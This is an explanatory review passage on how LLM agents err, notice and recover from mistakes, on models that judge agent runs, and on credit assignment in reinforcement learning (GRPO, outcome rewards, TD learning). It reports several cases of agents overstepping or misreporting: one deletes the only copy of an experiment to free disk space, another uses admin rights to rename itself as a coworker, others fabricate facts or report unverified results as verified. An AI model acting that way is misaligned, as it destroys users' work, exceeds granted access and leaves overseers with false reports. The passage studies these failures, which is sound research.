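The researchers had a language model read what each agent wrote after its mistake to judge whether the agent had noticed it. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did acknowledge it were usually reacting to an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

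Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which the agent doesn't recover (69.5% of runs), doesn't notice (38.5%) and carries on regardless (72.6%). All three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs, less often than the 19% or so expected if they were unrelated.

Software agents noticed their mistakes least often but recovered from them most often. They overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, while terminal agents noticed most of theirs. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each environment provides. A software test can expose an error the agent has overlooked, and after the agent changes the code, the same test can confirm that the change worked. A terminal may report that a command failed, but it often gives the agent no way to check whether the whole task is on course.

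Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it in either domain. In software tasks, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed (slightly above the 72% given elsewhere in the paper). In terminal tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Combining the domains would make noticing look harmful, because most of the noticed mistakes were in terminal tasks, where agents rarely recovered.

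The feedback explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it, for example by removing the tests from the same software tasks. Mistakes in the software runs may also have been less serious than those in the terminal runs. The paper's counts imply that agents solved about 76% of software tasks when annotators marked no mistake and 72% when they marked at least one. For terminal tasks, the figures are about 50% and 19%. That gap may overstate the harm mistakes do, since a hard task can cause both the mistake and the failure. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because the samples are small.

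Defining recovery as solving the task also counts runs in which the agent did lasting damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It finished the build, so the run counted as solved. A separate safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three-quarters of them irreversible. Annotators had marked more than half of these actions as correct steps. The number of solved runs that included an irreversible, destructive action was 3 or 14, depending on which of two language models did the audit.

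### Short bursts of errors

The step labels also show how often one mistake follows another. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

The simplest model of these figures is a two-state chain, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was right. Let a be the chance of an error after a correct step and b the chance after a wrong one. Once a burst of errors starts, it continues with probability b at each step, so its average length is

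1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b)

That gives 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in terminal tasks. Over a long run, the share of wrong steps settles at

a / (a + 1 − b)

or 4.8% in software and 11.2% in terminal tasks. The actual shares were 4.3% and 10.9%, so the chain gets the overall error rate about right. It also predicts how quickly the effect of one error fades:

| Steps after an error | Chance of an error, software | Chance of an error, terminal tasks |
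|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 36% |
| 3 | 10% | 24% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 11% |
| Long-run average | 4.8% | 11% |

Terminal agents went on to fail in 81% of the runs in which they made a mistake. These mistakes probably did more harm than raising the chance of error on the next few steps. Ten steps after a mistake, an agent is hardly more likely to make another than an agent that hasn't made one, so most agents would have plenty of time to recover if that were the only harm.

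Even the short-lived effect may not be entirely causal. Suppose 19% of terminal runs are so hard that every step has a 58% chance of being wrong, regardless of earlier steps, and the other 81% contain no mistakes. Steps would then be wrong 58% of the time after a wrong step and 5% of the time after a correct one. These are almost exactly the observed rates, even though no error in this example causes another.

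The real runs were less extreme, but they show signs of such a mixture. The chain predicts that an agent will finish a 31-step terminal run without a mistake about 18% of the time. Annotators found no mistakes in 55% of the terminal runs, which averaged 31 steps. For software runs, the chain predicts about 40%, and the actual figure was 54%. Variation in run length probably explains some of the gap, but mistakes also seem to have been concentrated in a minority of difficult runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the jump from 5.3% to 58.1% to one error making the next more likely, but these data can't show how much of the jump has that cause. Planting errors, as in the experiments on self-conditioning, avoids this problem.

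### Correct steps on a wrong premise

The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a mistake can do lasting damage without showing up as a long burst of errors. Suppose the shop agent wrongly notes that a popular drink has been discontinued. Every later order that leaves out the drink is reasonable given that note, so an annotator could mark only the note as wrong while the shop keeps losing sales.

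In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 shorter runs by a different rule. Once an agent made a mistake, they counted every later step that depended on it as wrong too, until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. By this rule, 63% of the steps in failed runs on GAIA's questions were wrong, as were 48% of those in failed customer-service conversations. In Rahman and colleagues' terminal runs that contained a mistake, the share was roughly a fifth. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, but the average burst length of 1.7 steps clearly depends on what counts as an error.

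Rahman and colleagues also had a language model decide whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. These results fit the idea that agents start with a bad assumption and then act on it, although the two models used as judges agreed only moderately about which mistakes were new.

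A correct last step is weak evidence that an agent has solved its task. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs. About 91% of all steps in these two domains were correct, so most runs would end on a correct step even if the last step were unrelated to the outcome.

### Contrary evidence that agents don't use

An agent could still abandon a wrong premise if it came across evidence against it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering questions that required research. A fresh instance of the language model Claude read each run in full and recorded where the fault began, how it spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

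The fault typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and led to a visible failure much later. In 42% of runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, the agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never carried out.

Evidence of the error appeared before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs (72%). In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

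An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs had some kind of response, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, a coordinating agent noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and ordered a different next action, but the team kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop returned in a different form.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another collection in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for the location of some files. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up. It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

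The finding that no response removed the error is weak evidence about how often agents undo their mistakes. Every run in the sample had failed, and the researchers defined the fault as the earliest one whose consequences reached the failure, so a mistake that an agent had completely undone could not have counted. The 72% figure doesn't have this problem, but it lacks a comparison with successful runs, which may also contain plenty of evidence that agents ignore. Claude also knew that each run had failed, and evidence is easier to recognise in hindsight.

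No human checked the annotations, but 88 of the runs already had human labels for the step that decided the outcome. Claude chose the same step in 40 of them and was within one step in 52. When Claude's choice differed from the human label, it was usually an earlier step, often because the team's plan contained the wrong assumption before anyone acted on it.

The annotations also raise doubts about whether restoring a saved state is an adequate remedy. Claude judged that returning an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. The researchers didn't rerun any agents to check these judgements.

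Some of the agents had no chance to recover. In the collection that supplied most of the runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of one system's 58 runs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. About 16 of the 95 annotated runs ended this way. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a simple text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

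### Early wrong turns

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in a much simpler setting, where they could identify a wrong step exactly. Their agents answered questions by moving through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. A route to the answer always existed. They defined the first error as the first move that took the agent off every best route, and counted the agent as having recovered if it still reached the answer.

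The researchers compared four ways of choosing a move, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The simplest took whichever move looked best at the time. Beam search kept the eight best-looking partial routes. Lookahead simulated two moves ahead before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulated many routes and used the results to choose the next move. A "trap" in the table is a first move that looks good but leads away from the answer.

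| Method | Recovered after first error | Average step of first error | Chose a trap first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking move | 5.4% | 1.6 | 55.6% |
| Beam search | 11.4% | 2.0 | 71.9% |
| Lookahead | 22.4% | 2.8 | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 29.7% | 3.2 | 17.8% |

Agents made their first errors at different points depending on the method, so the averages don't show whether some methods improved recovery or only delayed the first error. The researchers therefore compared recovery by the position of the first error. Agents that used the first two methods rarely recovered after an early first error. Agents that used lookahead recovered more often wherever the first error occurred.

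An experiment that controlled the first move gives clearer evidence that this move mattered. When the researchers forced every agent to start correctly, the methods performed about equally well. When they forced every agent into a trap, all of them failed, though partly because some traps made the answer impossible to reach.

These questions also gave agents little room to recover, since most needed only a few moves. And the methods that looked ahead could simulate the effect of each move exactly, while a shop agent can't know in advance how customers will respond to a price. Even exact simulation fails if the payoff comes too late. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that looks k steps ahead on a task of H steps can miss this many payoffs:

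(H − 1) / (k + 1), rounded down

With 100 steps and a two-step lookahead, that is 33 payoffs, each arriving just after the simulation stops.

In the researchers' own tests on ALFWorld's household tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, almost the same as the 77.8% for an agent using FLARE. This is a reason to doubt their conclusion that better step-by-step reasoning can't replace this kind of planning. A model that reasons at length may already be considering the consequences of its moves.

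### Finding the first mistake

Another model might find the mistakes that an agent misses. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their annotated runs into a test called TRAVERSE. A language model acting as a judge reads a complete run and identifies the first wrong step, or marks the run as having none. The table shows how often six judges identified the exact step in runs that contained a mistake.

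| Judge | Software | Terminal tasks | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The biology runs were much shorter, which probably explains much of the difference. Exact agreement is also a strict test, because the human annotators sometimes disagreed. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's score on software from 21.9% to 48.7%. That precision may be good enough for a person debugging a run, but an automatic system that has to stop an agent before it deletes something needs to be more precise.

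Some judges failed because they didn't notice any mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 found one in only 31.7% of the flawed software runs, so it could have located the right step in at most that share. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the flawed runs, but about two in five of the software runs it flagged had no mistake. Both fell well short of the checker in the earlier calculation, which caught 90% of errors as they happened.

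Judges did better on the shorter runs in AgentProcessBench, where Fan and colleagues tested 20 models. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first error or recognised that there was none. This second figure isn't comparable with the TRAVERSE scores, because it includes credit for error-free runs. The strongest judges tended to call too many steps correct and had particular trouble with steps that were neither helpful nor harmful.

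Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to do the job. It started as a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and learned from 1,904 annotated software and terminal runs, first by imitating written analyses and then by reinforcement learning. Because most steps are correct, the researchers designed the reward so that approving every step of a flawed run scored zero. They multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout approved by the share of wrong steps it caught. Averaging the two shares would have given 0.5 for approving everything. Scout also received a smaller reward for correctly judging whether a run contained a mistake.

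In the reported tests, Scout located the first mistake better than much larger models did on 258 software and terminal runs it hadn't seen. It could also locate first mistakes in the biology runs, although its training included no biology. This suggests that a model can learn to find mistakes without being very large. But Scout was trained on labels from the same annotators who labeled the test runs, so some of its advantage may come from having learned what they tended to count as a mistake. The other models had only a written definition.

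The researchers also used Scout to choose among several complete attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks out of 89. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when it chose from the same attempts. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Scout's selections succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude and 76.8% for one by Gemini 3.5 Flash. On biology tasks, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

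Fan and colleagues found that step-level judgements could also help in choosing among several attempts at a task. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose among eight attempts at questions from GAIA, it picked a correct one 56.6% of the time if it judged only the outcome, and 64.2% if it also considered the individual steps. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, which would make the improvement four questions.

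Selection requires several full attempts at each task, about five on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench, and doesn't repair any of them. Scout chose the attempt it rated most likely to be correct overall, so the gains don't depend on finding the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could interrupt an agent as soon as it goes wrong, but they tested Scout only on finished runs. To interrupt an agent in time, Scout would have to detect a mistake without seeing what followed.

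## The case that a final outcome is enough to learn from

Step-level feedback is hard to get because language-model judges often miss the first mistake in a run and human annotators have to read whole runs. Developers can instead train an agent by reinforcement learning using only the score at the end of each run. This adjusts the probability of every decision in the run, even though nobody knows which decisions contributed to the score.

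### From one score to an update for every step

Suppose the shop agent finishes a run of H steps and gets a score R, which is 1 if the shop made a profit and 0 if it didn't. For each step, a policy-gradient method works out which small change to the model's weights would make the chosen action more likely in that situation. It multiplies each change by the same R, whether the step was good or bad, then adds the results and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

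To see why this works, start with the probability of a particular run τ:

P(τ) = (chance of the environment's responses) × π(u(1)) × π(u(2)) × … × π(u(H))

Here π(u(t)) is the probability that the policy gave to the action at step t. The average score is the sum of P(τ) × R(τ) over all possible runs. Changing the weights changes only P(τ), so:

slope of the average score = sum of R(τ) × slope of P(τ)

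= sum of P(τ) × R(τ) × slope of ln P(τ)

The second line holds because the slope of ln P is the slope of P divided by P. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum. The environment's part drops out, because the way customers respond to a given price doesn't depend on the model's weights. This leaves:

slope of the average score = average over runs of R × [slope of ln π(u(1)) + … + slope of ln π(u(H))]

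The right-hand side is the update described above, averaged over many runs, so the update is correct on average and the developer doesn't need a model of the customers. But the average has to weight each run by its probability under the current policy. Runs from an older policy come in the wrong proportions, so the developer has to reweight them.

With scores of 1 and 0, a failed run would have no effect. Developers therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, so that failures count against the actions in them. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) explains that this leaves the update correct on average as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the run it is applied to. The probabilities of all possible actions at a step sum to 1, so adding a constant to every score has effects that cancel out on average.

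### Eight runs with two successes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and succeeds twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

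each step of a successful run: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73

each step of a failed run: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58

These numbers are called advantages. *OR Else* (2026) points out that they depend slightly on the formula for the standard deviation. The other common formula divides by seven instead of eight and gives +1.62 and −0.54.

When a failed run contains useful steps, GRPO penalises them along with the rest. Suppose that in half of its runs, the shop agent counts goods in transit before ordering. It succeeds in 40% of those runs and 10% of the others, so its overall success rate is 25%. The table applies the advantages above to 800 runs.

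| | Successes | Failures | Total advantage | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts goods in transit (400 runs) | 160 | 240 | +139 | +0.35 |
| Doesn't count them (400 runs) | 40 | 360 | −139 | −0.35 |

The update penalises the useful step in 60% of the runs that contain it, but over many runs the updates make the step more likely. A habit that makes no difference, such as thanking the supplier, would have an average advantage of zero. If counting the goods raised the success rate only from 24% to 26%, its average advantage would be 0.02, and the agent would need far more runs to distinguish the effect from chance.

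The group mean includes the run being scored, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on that run. This is harmless here. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other runs, up to a constant factor, which is 7/8 for eight runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the agent learns because it changes how much each task counts. It doubles the update on a task the agent solves half the time, but multiplies it by ten on a task the agent solves 1% of the time. Within a single task, the update still points in the right direction when the group is large, and *SocialRL* (2026) calculates that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to the group's size.

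*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) raises the further objection that the mean of a few runs is only an estimate of the true success rate. For example, if an agent succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no success and produce no update. In the remaining groups, the mean averages about 18%, so each success gets too little credit. The argument above still holds, because subtracting the mean pushes the policy in the right direction when averaged over all groups, including those with no update.

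The standard version of GRPO also divides each run's contribution by the run's length, so each token of a long failure gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. This can encourage longer answers, and a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects it.

### How much information the total score contains

A method that is correct on average could still need an impractical number of runs. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that outcome data are not fundamentally less informative than step-level data. The usual view was that they are, because a learner has to judge whole runs and the number of possible runs grows exponentially with length.

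They consider a fixed collection of N runs by an old policy, each with only a total score between 0 and 1. The learner looks for a reward function that gives every step a value, chosen so that the values in each run add up as closely as possible to its total. It can then use these values to predict how well a new policy would do. If the true reward function is among m candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

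prediction error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C · ln(m/δ) / N)

C measures how well the old runs cover what the new policy would do. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, between how often the new policy would reach a situation and take an action there and how often the old policy did. The old runs must therefore include everything the new policy would do, though any of it can be up to C times rarer in the old data.

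The old runs don't have to include the new policy's whole sequence of actions. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and no choice affects the next situation. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. At each step, the new policy takes that option twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But it takes the first option at all 20 steps about a million times as often. A bound based on whole runs would use that larger ratio instead of C.

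Totals can reveal the value of individual steps even though an overestimate of one step can cancel an underestimate of another. The proof relies on different runs passing through the same situation. Suppose the shop can have a cautious or a bold spring, both of which leave it in the same position by July, followed by a cautious or a bold autumn. The data include all four combinations. If the learner overvalues the cautious spring by 10 points, it has to undervalue both autumns by 10 points to match the totals. It then has to overvalue the bold spring by 10 points as well, so it still compares the two springs correctly.

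Jia and colleagues conclude that a developer can fill in the missing step rewards and use any method designed for step-level data. If step-level feedback works better in experiments, they suspect the cause is the learning algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. But their abstract qualifies "no more statistically difficult" with "up to polynomial factors in horizon". With C fixed, their bound allows the number of runs needed to grow with the cube of the task's length. That is far slower than exponential growth, but training could still take a very long time for an agent whose runs take hours.

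### When long tasks break the coverage condition

An agent that reads its whole transcript before each action is almost never in exactly the same situation twice. If the transcript counts as part of the situation, the July position after a cautious spring differs from the one after a bold spring, and the argument about crossing runs no longer works. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model adds each token to its context, coverage of situations amounts to coverage of whole runs.

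Small changes in the policy can then make C very large. If a new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a particular 100-step run, it is about 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole run. The number of runs needed under the bound grows in proportion to C.

A short summary of the situation can avoid this problem if it contains everything that matters, as the positions of the disks did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. For a shop, the summary would need to include stock, cash, orders in transit and true demand, some of which the agent can't observe. It would also need the agent's notes, because they affect what the agent does next.

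Coverage also fails if the old policy never reached the later part of a task. If every old run ended in bankruptcy in January, the data contain nothing about running the shop in June, and step-level labels on those runs wouldn't help. The theorem then no longer guarantees good results from either kind of data, but it doesn't show that outcome data are worse.

The theorem covers only data collected in advance. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects new runs as it goes. They prove that outcomes are again almost as informative as step rewards when a related coverage condition holds. But outcomes can be much less informative even when the task is short. The paper constructs a family of two-step tasks in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward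 function. If the learner sees the reward for each step, the number grows only with the square of that complexity. The paper also shows that fitting a reward function first and then using it to explore can leave the learner permanently stuck.

A learner also has to find a successful run before it can learn from one. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that has to produce one correct sequence of tokens. If the model already has a reasonable chance of producing it, outcome rewards can make the model reliable with close to the fewest possible checks. If the model does no better than guessing, the number of checks needed can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

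Someone opening a six-digit combination lock, for example, may need a million attempts if they find out only whether the whole code is correct, but at most 60 if they get feedback after each digit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu present this barrier as computational rather than statistical, so it is compatible with the theorem by Jia and colleagues. A learner may have enough information to score any run correctly and still take too long to find a good one.

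The same problem affects GRPO. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success, so it learns nothing from them. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning on test results barely helped the students in the bug-fixing comparison by Li and colleagues.

### The practical advantages of a final test

Many tasks already have a final test. Software projects come with automated tests, and an agent running a shop can be judged by the shop's bank balance. Feedback on each step usually takes more work to produce. One way to produce it without human labels is to restart a run several times from each step and count how often it succeeds, but a 30-step run with eight restarts per step requires 240 extra attempts.

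Developers also have to be careful how they turn these success rates into rewards. Jia and colleagues construct a task, scored from 0 to 1, in which the learned policy falls at least a third of a point short of the best policy if each step's reward is the final score expected after that step. Rewarding each step by how much it improves on the score the policy would normally achieve from that situation avoids the problem.

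Supporters of outcome rewards also argue that a final test is harder to game than a learned step-by-step grader. If a grader has learned to give stock checks high scores, training the shop agent on those scores could produce an agent that checks the stock ten times before every order. A reward based on the shop's net assets at the end of the year wouldn't encourage the extra checks. A learned grader also gives the agent a chance to exploit the grader's mistakes at every step.

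This argument is plausible, but it depends on the quality of the final test. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space still finished its task, so a reward based only on task success would have reinforced the deletion. Researchers would have to train the same agent against both kinds of signal to find out which one it exploits more.

### Learning to find errors from outcomes alone

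Outcome rewards may even be able to produce the step-level graders that developers would otherwise train on labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge finished solutions. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as right or wrong and predicts whether the final result is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward.

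The researchers used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It applies the same advantage to the reasoning, the step labels and the final prediction. If checking the steps carefully makes a correct prediction more likely, training should reinforce that checking, as it reinforced counting goods in transit in the shop example.

They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first error in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none, and on AgentProcessBench, the collection of labelled agent runs described earlier. The maths scores combine accuracy on solutions with and without errors, and the agent scores show how often the judge correctly identified the first error.

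| Model | Maths, before training | Maths, after | Agent tasks, before | Agent tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 | 43.7% | 49.1% |

The maths training used only 3,200 solutions, each labelled as right or wrong overall. The better of the two models scored higher than GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), which the researchers only prompted to act as judges, but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). Better mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the gains. When the researchers trained the Instruct model to solve problems instead of judging them, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Written reasoning mattered a great deal, as a version that gave its labels without first writing out its reasoning gained only 0.7 points.

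The gains on agent tasks were much smaller, at 2.5 and 5.4 points, with 4.5 points for a third model, Qwen3-8B. They were also uneven across benchmarks, as Qwen3-8B improved by 17.2 points on GAIA but got 3.2 points worse on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. A judge usually has to check each step of a mathematical solution to tell whether the answer is right. An agent can fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, without taking any step that is clearly wrong. The researchers express this as a lower bound:

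information about the steps in the judge's reasoning ≥ U − E − L

U is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate, and L is the uncertainty that would remain if the correct step labels were known. Suppose the judge initially gives each of two outcomes a 50% chance, so U is 1 bit, and ends up wrong 10% of the time, so E is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, L is zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the labels leave an 80% chance of one outcome and 20% of the other, L is 0.72 bits. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

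The runs annotated by Rahman and colleagues support this explanation. Agents solved 58% of the tasks in which annotators marked no mistake and 30% of those in which annotators marked one, so a judge who knew whether a run contained a mistake could still be quite unsure of its outcome.

Even in maths, a judge can learn to predict outcomes without learning to find errors. As the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suspect it learned to recognise solutions that were probably wrong without working out where the error was. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both, so a developer who checked only outcome predictions would have missed the difference.

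Finding errors more accurately also did little to help the best judge, the Thinking model, choose between answers. Training raised its score for locating errors by almost 25 points, but when it picked one of eight solutions to each problem, the share it chose correctly rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

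## The case that a final outcome misleads learning

Training on final outcomes can be right on average but still go wrong in practice, because developers can do only a limited number of runs, which leaves credit assignment (working out which steps caused the outcome) partly to guesswork. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that arise when every step in a run gets the same credit: training reinforces redundant steps in successful runs and suppresses sound steps in failed ones. If the shop agent checks the same shelf five times in a profitable month, it becomes more likely to do so again. If it negotiates a good price for water and then wastes the money on crisps, it becomes less likely to negotiate.

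Over enough runs these errors largely cancel, so much of the dispute is about how many runs are enough.

### How many runs it takes to judge one choice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the agent succeeds more often when it counts goods in transit. If p and q are the success rates with and without the habit, the standard formula for the number of runs needed with each option is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

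The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Success rate without the habit | Success rate with it | Runs needed per option |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 21% | 25,600 |

A habit with a tenth of the effect takes nearly 90 times as many runs to detect. At five hours a run, the low end for Vending-Bench, the runs in the last row would take about 29 years in total. Developers can do many runs at once. They can also use the same runs to judge other habits, as long as the agent varies those habits independently. If the agent counts goods in transit only when it also keeps careful notes, developers can't separate the effects of the two habits, however many outcomes they collect. A developer who tests 100 habits that have no effect should also expect about five of them to look useful or harmful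 by chance.

Reinforcement learning updates the model whether or not a result is statistically significant, so it is more relevant how often a batch of runs makes a helpful habit look harmful. With 290 runs with a habit and 290 without it, a habit that raises success from 20% to 30% looks harmful only about 0.3% of the time. If the habit raises success only to 21%, it looks harmful 38% of the time, so training would often push the agent away from it.

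### Waiting for the outcome or learning from estimates

One way to reduce this noise is to estimate the value of each situation, meaning the final score to expect from there. A Monte Carlo method averages the final scores of runs that passed through the situation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, updates the estimate as soon as the agent reaches the next situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the simplest version, shown here without discounting of later rewards:

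V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)]

Temporal difference (TD) learning treats its current estimate for the next situation as the true value, so the luck of later steps doesn't enter the update directly. If each of ten steps adds the same amount of independent noise, a full outcome has ten times the variance of a one-step update. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) breaks the variance of a full outcome into a sum over segments of the run, and shows that TD estimates also keep fluctuating when data are limited. On a random walk with five positions, Sutton found that TD learning converged faster and with less data than Monte Carlo learning, which uses the full outcome.

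But TD learning can be slow to update the estimates for early steps when the reward comes late. Suppose a task has ten steps, always in the same order, and ends with a score of 1. All estimates start at zero, and the learning rate α is 0.1.

| Runs completed | Step 10, either method | Step 9, TD | Step 1, TD | Step 1, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.19 |
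| 10 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.0000000001 | 0.65 |
| 97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The TD estimate for step 1 doesn't change until the tenth run, and it passes one half only around run 97. The Monte Carlo estimate passes one half on the seventh run, because each outcome updates every step directly.

A standard remedy passes each change back over several steps at once, multiplying it by a factor λ at each step. With λ = 0.9, step 1 in this chain receives 39% of the change from step 10 in the first run. In a 100-step chain, it would receive about 0.003% of the change from the last step.

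TD learning can also spread mistakes. Suppose a network overvalues a full storeroom. TD learning passes this error back to every earlier decision that led to one, which *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) calls "leakage propagation". Monte Carlo doesn't pass the error back, although a network that shares parameters between situations can still spread errors. In that paper's example, leakage hurt TD learning more than Monte Carlo once there were enough runs, because more data reduces the noise in Monte Carlo estimates but doesn't remove an error built into the network.

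Neither method works well with long delays. In experiments with agents that learned from images in simulated games, *TD or not TD* (2018) found that delaying rewards by two steps reduced performance by 8–12% for Monte Carlo and for a TD method that used 20 steps of real rewards before relying on an estimate. The same delay reduced performance by 30–40% for a TD method that used only five steps. With a delay of 32 steps, all the methods performed at a trivial level.

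### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) argued that delayed rewards make both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference (TD) learning much worse. In Monte Carlo learning, a single late reward can add variance to many estimates, and the number affected grows exponentially with the delay. According to the paper, the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its estimates also grows exponentially with the delay.

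Their proof for TD learning shows that the first update to an early step is exponentially small, as in the ten-step chain. Later updates in the chain are much larger, and the number of runs needed to reach one half grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a small first update doesn't by itself mean that learning takes exponentially many runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues claim an exponential slowdown for agents whose route varies from run to run. For an agent that always takes the same route, they report only that the slowdown is worse than quadratic.

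Their solution is to give the agent its reward earlier. A network reads the run and predicts the final score after every step, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction:

reward for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

For example, if the predicted chance of a profit rises from 40% to 60% when the shop agent cancels a duplicate order, that step earns a reward of 0.2. A correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the actual score, so the best policy stays the same. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward is always zero, and the agent can learn a step's value by averaging that step's own rewards.

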